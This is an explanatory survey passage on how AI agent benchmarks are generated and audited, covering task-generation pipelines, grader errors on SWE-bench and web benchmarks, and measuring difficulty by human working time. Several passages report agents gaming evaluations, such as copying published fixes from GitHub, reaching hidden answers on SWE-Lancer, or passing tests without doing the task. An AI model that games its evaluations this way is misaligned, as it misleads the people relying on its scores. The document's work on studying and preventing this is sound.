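In a long pipeline, an early mistake spreads to everything derived from it. *Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches requirements to every intermediate product and records what each was made from. When a check fails, the system goes back to the step at fault and rebuilds only what depends on it. For 220 household tasks in a simulator, the checks include restoring the starting state and carrying out the task to test the grader.

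Some tests have no correct end state. Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, generates tests for behavior such as sycophancy or self-preservation. From a researcher's description of the behavior, it creates scenarios, simulates the user and the tools in a conversation with the model being tested, and has a judge model score how strongly the behavior appears. Anthropic compared candidate judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Opus 4.1 puts transcripts in much the same order as people do. But one of Bloom's main measures is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10, and a rank correlation can't show whether people would give the same conversations a 7 or higher.

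### TASTE: choosing the solutions

TASTE, which Keren and colleagues released in May 2026, works in the opposite order. They used it to build τᶜ-Bench, a set of 278 new tasks for the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench. TASTE starts with a sequence of tool names, such as those for looking up a reservation, canceling it and sending a compensation certificate. With 12 tools there are about 36 million possible sequences of seven calls, and most make no sense.

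To find the sensible ones, TASTE uses a simple statistical model that picks each tool according to the two before it. It keeps two tables of counts, one from sequences that a language model found plausible and one from sequences it found implausible. For a tool t after a pair of calls c, the score from the plausible table is

S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + 0.1) / (C⁺(c) + 0.1 × N)

Here C⁺(c, t) is the number of times t followed c in plausible sequences, C⁺(c) is the number of times any tool did, and N is the number of tools. The added 0.1 gives untried tools a small chance. S⁻ is the same score from the implausible table. The probability of choosing t is proportional to

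[S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ]^θ

The weight λ sets how much the bad examples count, and Keren and colleagues used λ = 1. The exponent θ, which they call a temperature, falls from 3 toward 1 during training. A higher θ makes the formula favor tools with a good record more strongly.

Suppose there are ten tools, and the last two calls looked up a reservation and canceled it. Suppose also that this pair of calls appears 9 times in the plausible table, followed 6 times by a call to issue a certificate, and 4 times in the implausible table, followed 3 times by a call to change the canceled flights.

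- For the certificate, S⁺ is 6.1/10 = 0.61 and S⁻ is 0.1/5 = 0.02, a ratio of 30.5.
- For the flight change, S⁺ is 0.1/10 = 0.01 and S⁻ is 3.1/5 = 0.62, a ratio of 0.016.
- For a tool that has never followed this pair, the ratio is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5.

With θ = 1, the sampler is about 60 times as likely to pick the certificate as the untried tool. But it is still about 30 times as likely to pick the untried tool as the flight change, so it explores new combinations while avoiding those with a bad record.

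Training starts from the existing τ²-bench solutions and lasts 3,000 attempts. On each attempt, the sampler draws a sequence of up to 15 calls. Given this sequence and the company policy, Gemini 3 Flash judges whether a realistic customer could need it. If so, every run of three consecutive calls goes into the plausible table. If not, Gemini identifies the calls at fault, and only the runs that end on those calls go into the implausible table.

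In the airline domain, this raised the share of valid sequences from 6.7% for tools drawn at random to 86.7%. A sampler trained only on the existing solutions reached 16.7%. "Valid" here means only that the language model accepted the sequence, and the sampler that reached 86.7% had been trained on the same model's judgments. The samples may also have been small, since all three rates are consistent with a sample size of 30.

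The trained sampler then produces 2,000 different sequences, and TASTE selects 50 or 114 of them to match the number of tasks in the original domain. It first measures the distance between each pair of sequences, which is the smallest total of edits needed to turn one into the other. Adding or removing a call counts as 1. Replacing a call counts as 0.33 if the two tools do similar jobs, such as searching for direct and for one-stop flights, 0.66 if the jobs differ but both tools read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. Two sequences that differ in the kind of flight search and in one extra call are therefore 1.33 apart. TASTE then uses k-medoids clustering to group similar sequences and selects the most central member of each group, which avoids near-duplicates and unusual sequences. The language model then checks each selected sequence again.

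The new tasks use more combinations of tools. Keren and colleagues compared them with the airline tasks in τ-Bench Verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark. The reference solutions in τ-Bench Verified contain 24 different sequences of three consecutive tool calls, while those in τᶜ-Bench contain 333. The average distance between two solutions rose by 124%. Much of that increase may reflect length, because the average airline solution grew from 2.8 calls to 11.4, and longer sequences can differ in more places.

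Another comparison holds length constant by matching 100 airline sequences that GPT-6 Luna wrote directly with 100 TASTE sequences of the same lengths. The TASTE set contained 68 distinct sequences and the GPT-6 Luna set 56. The share of runs of two to six calls that were distinct averaged 84% for TASTE and 49% for GPT-6 Luna. The average distance between sequences was nearly the same, at 3.51 for TASTE and 3.34 for GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-6 Luna spread its calls slightly more evenly over the tools. TASTE's advantage is therefore that it combines tools in more ways, and this advantage is smaller than the comparison with the old benchmark suggests.

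### TASTE: writing and checking the tasks

For each chosen sequence, Gemini 3 Flash writes a scenario with invented names and reservation numbers, and step-by-step instructions for the simulated customer. A second model call writes the database records the scenario needs. This first version is deliberately wordy and explicit, so that any failure indicates a broken task rather than a hard one. Simple rules then confirm that every call has its arguments, that the records exist and that the reference solution runs. A language model also checks the instructions against company policy.

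The last check is a trial run by an agent that receives hints. It sees the tool calls of the reference solution in shuffled order, with about 30% of each call's arguments masked, rounded up. A hint might read `send_certificate(user_id=????, amount=???)`. The hints are partial because an agent with complete hints could copy the solution without talking to the customer, while an agent with none might fail a sound task just because it is hard. If the agent doesn't reach the target state, the system repairs or rewrites the task, and eventually moves on to another sequence from the same group.

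Keren and colleagues tested this verifier on older tasks, using the corrections in τ-Bench Verified as labels. They counted an original task as valid if the correctors left it unchanged, and as invalid if they changed an action or largely rewrote the instructions. The test set had 50 airline tasks, 8 of them invalid, and 86 retail tasks, 9 of them invalid. Precision, the share of accepted tasks that were valid, was 1.0 for airline and 0.97 for retail. Recall, the share of valid tasks that the verifier accepted, was 0.75 for airline and 0.83 for retail.

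Precision is high largely because most of these tasks were valid to begin with. Accepting every task would have given precisions of 0.84 and 0.90. The retail figures imply that the verifier accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks. If half of a batch of new drafts were invalid and the verifier accepted valid and invalid tasks at the same rates as before, its precision would be only about 0.79. The labels are also imperfect, because Yano and colleagues found faults in τ-bench tasks that had been through several rounds of repair.

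The hints also weaken the test of validity. An agent in a real run has to work out from the customer and the database which credit card to charge. If the hint shows the card number, the trial run succeeds even when nothing else in the task determines which card is correct. The verifier therefore shows that the target state can be reached, but not that the request has only one correct answer.

Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per domain, and writing, hardening and checking cost about $2.50 per task. τᶜ-Bench cost $725 in total.

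### Making the tasks harder

Once a task has passed the verifier, Gemini 3 Pro makes it harder without changing the reference solution. It looks for places where an agent might go wrong, using a list of human-written tactics. It adds decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route, and rewrites the customer's instructions to exploit them. The verifier runs again, and if the harder version keeps failing, the system tries a milder one. If that fails too, it keeps the original.

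One airline task has an explicit version and a harder version, and the correct sequence of ten tool calls is the same in both. In the explicit version, a customer named Liam Cohen gives his reservation numbers, names the flights he wants and asks for a $50 certificate for a delay. In the harder version, he makes the agent find the reservations, insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150.

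Keren and colleagues had Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each harden tasks in the airline and retail domains, then tested two agents on the results. Success rates fell by 36% to 55% on the tasks Gemini 3 hardened and by 16% to 37% on those GPT-5.2 hardened, so they chose Gemini.

The table gives success rates on τ-Bench Verified and then on τᶜ-Bench, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
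|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

Keren and colleagues also ran five of these agents with GPT-5.2 as the customer. Across the 33 combinations of agent, customer and domain, success was lower on the new tasks than on the old ones in 31, the same in one and slightly higher in one. They conclude that high scores on the old tasks often reflect saturation rather than a robust ability to solve tasks. That conclusion goes a bit far, because the new tasks have longer solutions and customers who mislead the agent. We would therefore expect lower scores even if the old scores were accurate for the old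 tasks.

The choice of model to play the customer also affects scores a lot. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the new airline tasks when it played the customer itself and 56% when GPT-5.2 did. In the table, Gemini 3 Flash's score drops more than Claude's or GPT-5.2's in every domain. Gemini models wrote, checked and hardened the tasks, so the tasks may target weaknesses that Gemini models share. The old tasks may also have overstated Gemini 3 Flash's ability.

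Harder tasks are useful only if they separate stronger models from weaker ones, and the results here are mixed. The gap between the best and worst agents in the table grew from 23 to 51 points in the airline domain, but shrank from 45 to 32 in retail and from 55 to 45 in telecom.

In a trial on AppWorld, generated tasks barely distinguished two models that scored far apart on the original tasks. On a sample of AppWorld's own tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 88% and DeepSeek 3.1 solved 42%. On 50 tasks that GPT-5.4 wrote from TASTE's sequences, they solved 86% and 84%. Hardening the tasks lowered both scores by 30 points, to 56% and 54%, but did not restore the gap. The original sample had only 24 tasks and each model ran once, but a 46-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

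### AutoGym's blueprints

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) argues that the difficulty of tasks a model writes in one pass is "largely cosmetic," because the wording is convoluted but models of similar ability still solve them. The paper's system, built at Amazon, starts with a blueprint that sets out how to solve the task, what the environment must contain and how to check the result, then builds the environment from it. Separate settings control how many steps of reasoning the task needs, how much the request leaves unsaid and how many distractors the environment contains.

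In one worked example, a metals buyer asks whether his Asia-Pacific vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter." The blueprint requires the agent to filter a delivery log by region, type of goods and quarter, compute the share of deliveries that arrived on time, and look up the required share in a table of policies. The environment also includes an 85% threshold for a different measure, 8 deliveries whose region changed during the quarter, and 12 filed under a retired category name. The log returns only 50 rows at a time.

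AutoGym computes the correct answer by running the solution on the finished database, instead of using numbers that a model made up earlier. This protects against one of the main risks of scenario-first generation. In this example, 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, which misses the 90% requirement.

It doesn't show whether the request has only one reasonable reading. "Hitting the mark" might refer to the other measure, and if the retired name covers the same goods, a careful analyst could well include those 12 deliveries. The grader rejects that choice because it accepts only answers within one percentage point of 81.25%.

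Noronha and colleagues compared AutoGym's office tasks with expert-written tasks and with tasks from Agent World Model, an earlier generator. Each model attempted each task eight times. A task counted as hard if its average score was below 0.30 and easy if it was at least 0.80.

| Tasks | Hard for Claude Opus 4.6 | Easy for Claude Opus 4.6 | Hard for gpt-oss-120b | Easy for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
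| Experts (300) | 21.5% | 66.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Agent World Model (217) | 4.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% | 78.0% |
| AutoGym, low settings (297) | 10.0% | 55.3% | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| AutoGym, higher settings (280) | 39.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% | 13.0% |

With the higher settings, AutoGym's tasks separate the two models better than the experts' tasks do. This supports the claim that the difficulty is real, although the comparison covers only two models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which generated the tasks, is closely related to one of them.

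The evidence for the blueprint itself is weaker. The comparison with Agent World Model doesn't test one-pass generation, because Agent World Model also works in several stages. AutoGym's share of hard tasks rose from 10% to 39% when only the settings changed, so the settings seem to matter more than the order of work. TASTE's results on AppWorld are consistent with this, since those tasks also began with a solution and were easy until the hardening step.

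AutoGym also shows how much apparent difficulty comes from broken tasks. With the higher settings, about 200 of the 350 drafts (57%) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and about 109 of them (39%) were hard. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143, so at least 38 tasks became easy after repair. Selecting the hardest drafts without repairing them would have kept a large share of the broken ones.

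### Realism, and where people still check

Writing a task to fit an existing solution can make its story odd. In the first version of one τᶜ-Bench retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, once because she accidentally closed it, and has the agent multiply $45.50 by three. She makes these requests because the sampled sequence contained those calls. The calls don't change the database, so they don't affect the grade, but they still count toward the coverage of the reference solutions.

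AutoGym has similar weak points. A language model gave the office tasks with the higher settings 78 out of 100 for how closely the tools resembled real ones. It gave them 86 for the realism of the environment, mainly because some distractors looked out of place.

OpenComputer's tasks start from what a user might want, but they are still limited to what the grader can check. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. That is few compared with the 1,000 finished tasks. But a model's ratings and a handful of examples are weak evidence that the tasks are realistic. Comparing the generated tasks with logs of what people actually ask for would be a better test.

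People still do much of the checking. In BenchAgents, developers reviewed every plan and program before the next agent used it. They changed roughly 41% of the verification plan's text and 34% of its code for the calendar benchmark, and 15% of the text and 5% of the code for the text benchmark. GPT-4o wrote those drafts, and current models would probably need fewer corrections.

Manual review also cut Agent World Model's 300 office tasks to 217. Human inspectors checked every office task that AutoGym kept, confirming that the answer could be reached, that no distractor blocked every route and that the grader matched the request. The inspectors, as well as the pipeline, therefore contributed to the quality of the finished set.

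TASTE relies on people the least. Keren and colleagues read the 15 tasks in τᶜ-Bench that no agent had solved, found them all valid, and attributed the failures to the agents. This is reassuring, because those tasks were the most likely to be impossible. But the check would miss a task with two defensible answers, because some agents would happen to pick the one the grader accepts, so the task would count as solved.

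## Whether the grader accepts the right solutions

A verdict on a run can be wrong because the task was unsound or because the grader misjudged the work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a condition for avoiding each error. *Task validity* means an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means the grader passes a run exactly when the work is done.

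It isn't always clear which condition a fault breaks. If a test requires a function name that the task statement never mentions, we can blame either the statement or the test. The effect on the score depends on the direction of the error. A *false fail* is a correct solution that the grader rejects, and a *false pass* is a wrong one that it accepts.

Suppose an agent really completes a share s of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share f of correct solutions and accepts a share g of wrong ones. Then

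measured pass rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

If a grader fails 10% of correct solutions (f = 0.10) and passes 15% of incorrect ones (g = 0.15), an agent that completes 60% of the tasks scores 0.54 + 0.06 = 60%. The score is right even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error cancel out. An agent that completes every task scores only 90%, and one that completes none scores 15%. False fails mostly lower the scores of strong agents, while false passes mostly raise the scores of weak ones. Together they multiply the gap between any two agents' scores by 1 − f − g, which is 0.75 here.

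### Tests that reject correct work

The audit that led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 looked mainly for false fails. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that the task statement leaves open. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the statement doesn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

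The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too strict. The task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes show the types that programmers have written into their code. The original fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram.

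In sympy-18199, the tests cover features that the issue doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The reported bug is that the function misses the solution x = 0 whenever p divides a. The pull request also fixed two other issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

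Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so it must have passed some of the 82 faulty tasks. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. There may be more than 82 faulty tasks, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how common overly strict tests are in SWE-bench Verified. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task statement and its tests, and asked whether the tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who had read the statement but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. Among tasks that earlier evidence had classified as overly strict or sound, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 of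 the 500 tasks, or 23%. Correcting for the two error rates hardly changes that figure, although both rates come from clear cases and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

One flagged task is to stop a date field in Django from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

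The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. To check whether the tests caused this gap, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements, then reran 2,186 patches (proposed code changes) that had failed only the tests for the new behavior, and 61% passed. Loosening any test will let some wrong patches through, so as a control they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed.

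If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. These gains are upper bounds because some of the loosened tests are too loose. For example, one test should check for a particular file path but accepts any absolute path containing "pylint."

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

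SWE-Bench Pro adds written requirements to each task, partly to prevent such faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter examined the task statements, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents with access to each task's code then investigated the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, which led it to withdraw its recommendation, lies between the two results. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly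 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose statement specifies one space, while the hidden test requires two.

The model scored 80.3% by passing 587 tasks. By the researcher's count, at least 56 of those tasks were broken, and by the engineers' count, at least 105 were. An agent that passed every working task and no broken ones would score only 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second.

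This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The agent review found that tests checking too little were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Agents can also pass an overly strict test by guessing or remembering the original programmer's choice. The last row of the table shows the result if they do this on 31% of the other broken tasks, the rate that Aggarwal and Hu found on SWE-bench Verified.

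| Highest possible score on SWE-Bench Pro | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| No broken task is passable | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks with weak tests are passable | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Agents also pass 31% of the other broken tasks | 84% | 83% |

To reach 80.3% under the last assumption, a model would have to solve about 96% of the tasks it could pass. Newer models have scored about that high on a repaired edition of the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks, discarded 89, and blocked the agents' internet access except for the connection to the model. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%.

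Their repairs also show that faulty tasks aren't always impossible. Of the 27 tasks whose instructions they repaired, 18 had originally been failed by every system they tried, but the other nine had each been passed by at least one. In one of the 18, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder name if an application's own name is unreadable. Agents reported "Sample.app" as instructed, but the test expected "Sample". Once the instructions said to drop the ".app" ending, all five systems passed.

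Copying is another explanation. During an earlier stage of the repairs, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 points on the full benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also reports that agents could find existing fixes unless the evaluator changed the setup. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

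So the 80.3% score doesn't contradict the audit. Weak tests and good guesses could produce it without any copying, although copying probably raised some models' scores substantially. The increase depends on the model and on what the harness allowed. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs on the repaired tasks. The repaired benchmark doesn't rule out memorized solutions either, because the original fixes were public before these models were trained.

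### Tests that accept wrong work

An audit that starts from tasks models fail will find few wrong solutions that pass the tests, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started this way. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post from February 2026, describes a model-assisted audit of 100 random tasks and lists lenient tests among the most common faults. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied one, so they could not catch a solution that still required it.

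Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for false passes by adding tests to SWE-bench Verified. Their method works in two stages:

1. A language model writes extra tests from the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the reference solution. A program then finds the lines of code that affect the fix or are affected by it, and the model adds tests for lines that no test has run.
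2. A model writes variants of the reference solution that contain subtle mistakes but pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant really behaves differently. If a wrong variant also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If the new tests reject a correct variant, the model loosens them.

The 30 leading submissions at the end of 2025 included 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the score of the submission that had been in first place fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

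Some of the rejections are debatable. In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 patches don't, so they crash if the password is a number. The original test tries only a text password. The new test is reasonable if Django should accept numeric passwords, but according to the researchers' summary, the issue doesn't mention them. The new test therefore arguably has the same fault that OpenAI found in sympy-18199.

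Yu and colleagues checked for this problem by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied too closely to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%. The harder tasks in SWE-Bench Pro don't appear to have better tests. On a sample of 150 of them, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

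*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes tests for each successful run. An agent lists the requirements in the task statement, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. Another agent then confirms, without relying on the reference solution, that the task statement requires the behavior. In one rejected run, an agent had added a feature that assigns values to a list in reverse order. The feature worked in the official tests, where the values came from outside the list, but gave a wrong result when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse.

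| Benchmark | Passing runs | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |

DeepSWE did worst even though its makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, so original tasks don't guarantee a good grader. The high share may also reflect task statements that list more requirements, any of which a patch can fail to meet.

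For SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% is much lower than the 19.8% from SWE-ABS. The two studies looked at different agents, which may explain part of the gap. But Yao and colleagues argue that SWE-ABS takes its expectations from the reference solution and can penalize choices that the task leaves open. They applied both methods to the same runs from three other benchmarks, and their per-run audit also rejected only half of the runs that SWE-ABS rejected. The 19.8% figure is therefore probably too high.

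Some false passes result from honest oversights. In others, the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task, for instance by copying an answer or passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. Stronger tests catch some of these cases, but preventing them also requires controlling what the agent can access during a run.

Overly strict tests may lower the leading submissions' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 7 to 12 points, and weak tests may raise them by about 15. These effects would nearly cancel out, although both figures are probably too large and may come from different groups of submissions. The overall score could still be roughly right while many individual tasks are graded incorrectly.

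### Graders for websites and desktops

Graders for agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard have the same problem. They usually check a web address, an answer or the final state of the computer. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible.

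| Benchmark | Setting | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Simulated websites | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Websites with images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The faults depend on how each benchmark works. WebArena failed an agent that had correctly identified the five posts recommending a single book, because its answer-matching rule didn't match the reply. An AssistantBench agent searching for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a test meant to block bots. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. WorkArena checks specific fields in a database, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there, although 24 runs are too few to show that errors are rare.

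These percentages are shares of failed runs. An agent that scores 40% fails 60% of its tasks, so false fails at the overall rate of 10.7% would lower its score by about 6 points. Dong and colleagues didn't examine successful runs, so they can't say how many points false passes add. Zhu and colleagues had already found false passes on WebArena, where they estimated that grading errors raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

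### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 widely used benchmarks and based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on the faults they found. To check task validity, a developer confirms that the tools work and the answer key is correct, clears leftover data between tasks, and writes an automatic solver to show that each task can be done. The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of grader. For example, a grader that matches text has to accept different wordings of the same answer, and one that compares end states has to detect unwanted changes as well as the required ones.

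Applied to ten benchmarks, the checklist turned up problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Several of the checks correspond to large errors:

| Check | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Keep the answers and tests out of the agent's reach | On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of them |
| Freeze the environment at release | Changes to live websites broke 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points |
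| Require an end state that trivial actions can't produce | An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks |
| Test generated code on varied inputs | KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points |
| Confirm that the evidence the grader looks for appears only when the task succeeds | CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, overstated performance by 32.5 points |

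The τ-bench result comes from deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that never reads the request also leaves it unchanged. The grader's verdict on the end state is correct, but it doesn't show whether the agent understood the rules. The do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find this fault before publication.

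A third part of the checklist covers reporting, and all ten benchmarks fell short on it. Developers meet it by publishing the tasks and grading code, giving statistical uncertainty, comparing scores with simple baselines, and estimating how much any known faults affect the results. The last of these may be the most useful, because passing the other checks doesn't show that errors are rare. For example, the checklist recommends having people verify a benchmark's tests, and SWE-bench Verified had met that standard before OpenAI found the 82 faulty tasks.

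### Models and people as auditors

Human review misses faults, as SWE-bench Verified showed, and it can be slow. Dan and colleagues used model-based audits to flag 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They then needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to check those tasks, repair many of them and test the repairs. A model can read a task statement and its tests in a single call, so it is practical to screen a whole benchmark with a model and repeat the screening later.

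Models also raise false alarms. In Aggarwal and Hu's test, GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Requiring Claude Opus 5.5 to agree cut this to 4%, but Claude alone did just as well. In Dan and colleagues' audit, engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of those flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. The models also missed faults. The engineers added missing requirements to 25 tasks after confirming flags, but a final review of the whole set led to the same fix in 94 more.

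People and models also disagree about what is wrong. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers agreed with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases and were more than twice as likely as the agents to name weak tests as the main problem. These figures don't show which side was right. Both reviewed only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious, so the audit doesn't measure how often either would call a sound task broken. In Dong and colleagues' study, two models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure on 74 of the 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed all 74.

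Running agents or tests often settles these disputes better than collecting more opinions. Dan and colleagues had strong agents attempt every task and examined the failures, which exposed 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of instructions, tests and reference solutions had missed. After repairing an instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the repair only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that at least one person could succeed from the instructions alone, although the tests might still reject another correct solution. A suspected false pass can be checked with a test that the reference solution passes and the suspect patch fails, but people or models still have to judge whether the task statement requires what that test checks.

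## Difficulty measured by human working time

A low pass rate can mean that a task is hard or that it is broken, and the rate changes whenever a stronger model comes out. Another way to measure difficulty is to time people doing the task. Working time has a familiar unit, so we can compare a database repair with a security exploit. It doesn't depend on current models, so a four-hour task remains a four-hour task after a model solves it. It can also rank tasks that no model has solved, which all have a pass rate of zero. When a person succeeds, their work can serve as a reference solution.

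The best-known measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

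### Where the times come from

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half.

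This method leaves out failed attempts. In the original study, some people gave up, some submitted wrong answers and some ran out of time after eight hours. Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight. METR's method records four hours, although the other two would have needed more than eight. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

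Unfamiliarity with the task has the opposite effect. Contractors have to learn code that project members already know, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need on the job. It suggests reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

Completion times vary a lot, even among similar people. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A task recorded at two hours could therefore easily have a true length of anywhere from 40 minutes to six hours. Averaging four independent attempts would cut that factor to less than two.

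If nobody has been timed completing a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used estimates from language models for a different benchmark and found that horizons double about every five months, close to the seven months in METR's original study. This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a model that overestimated every task by the same factor would produce the same doubling time.

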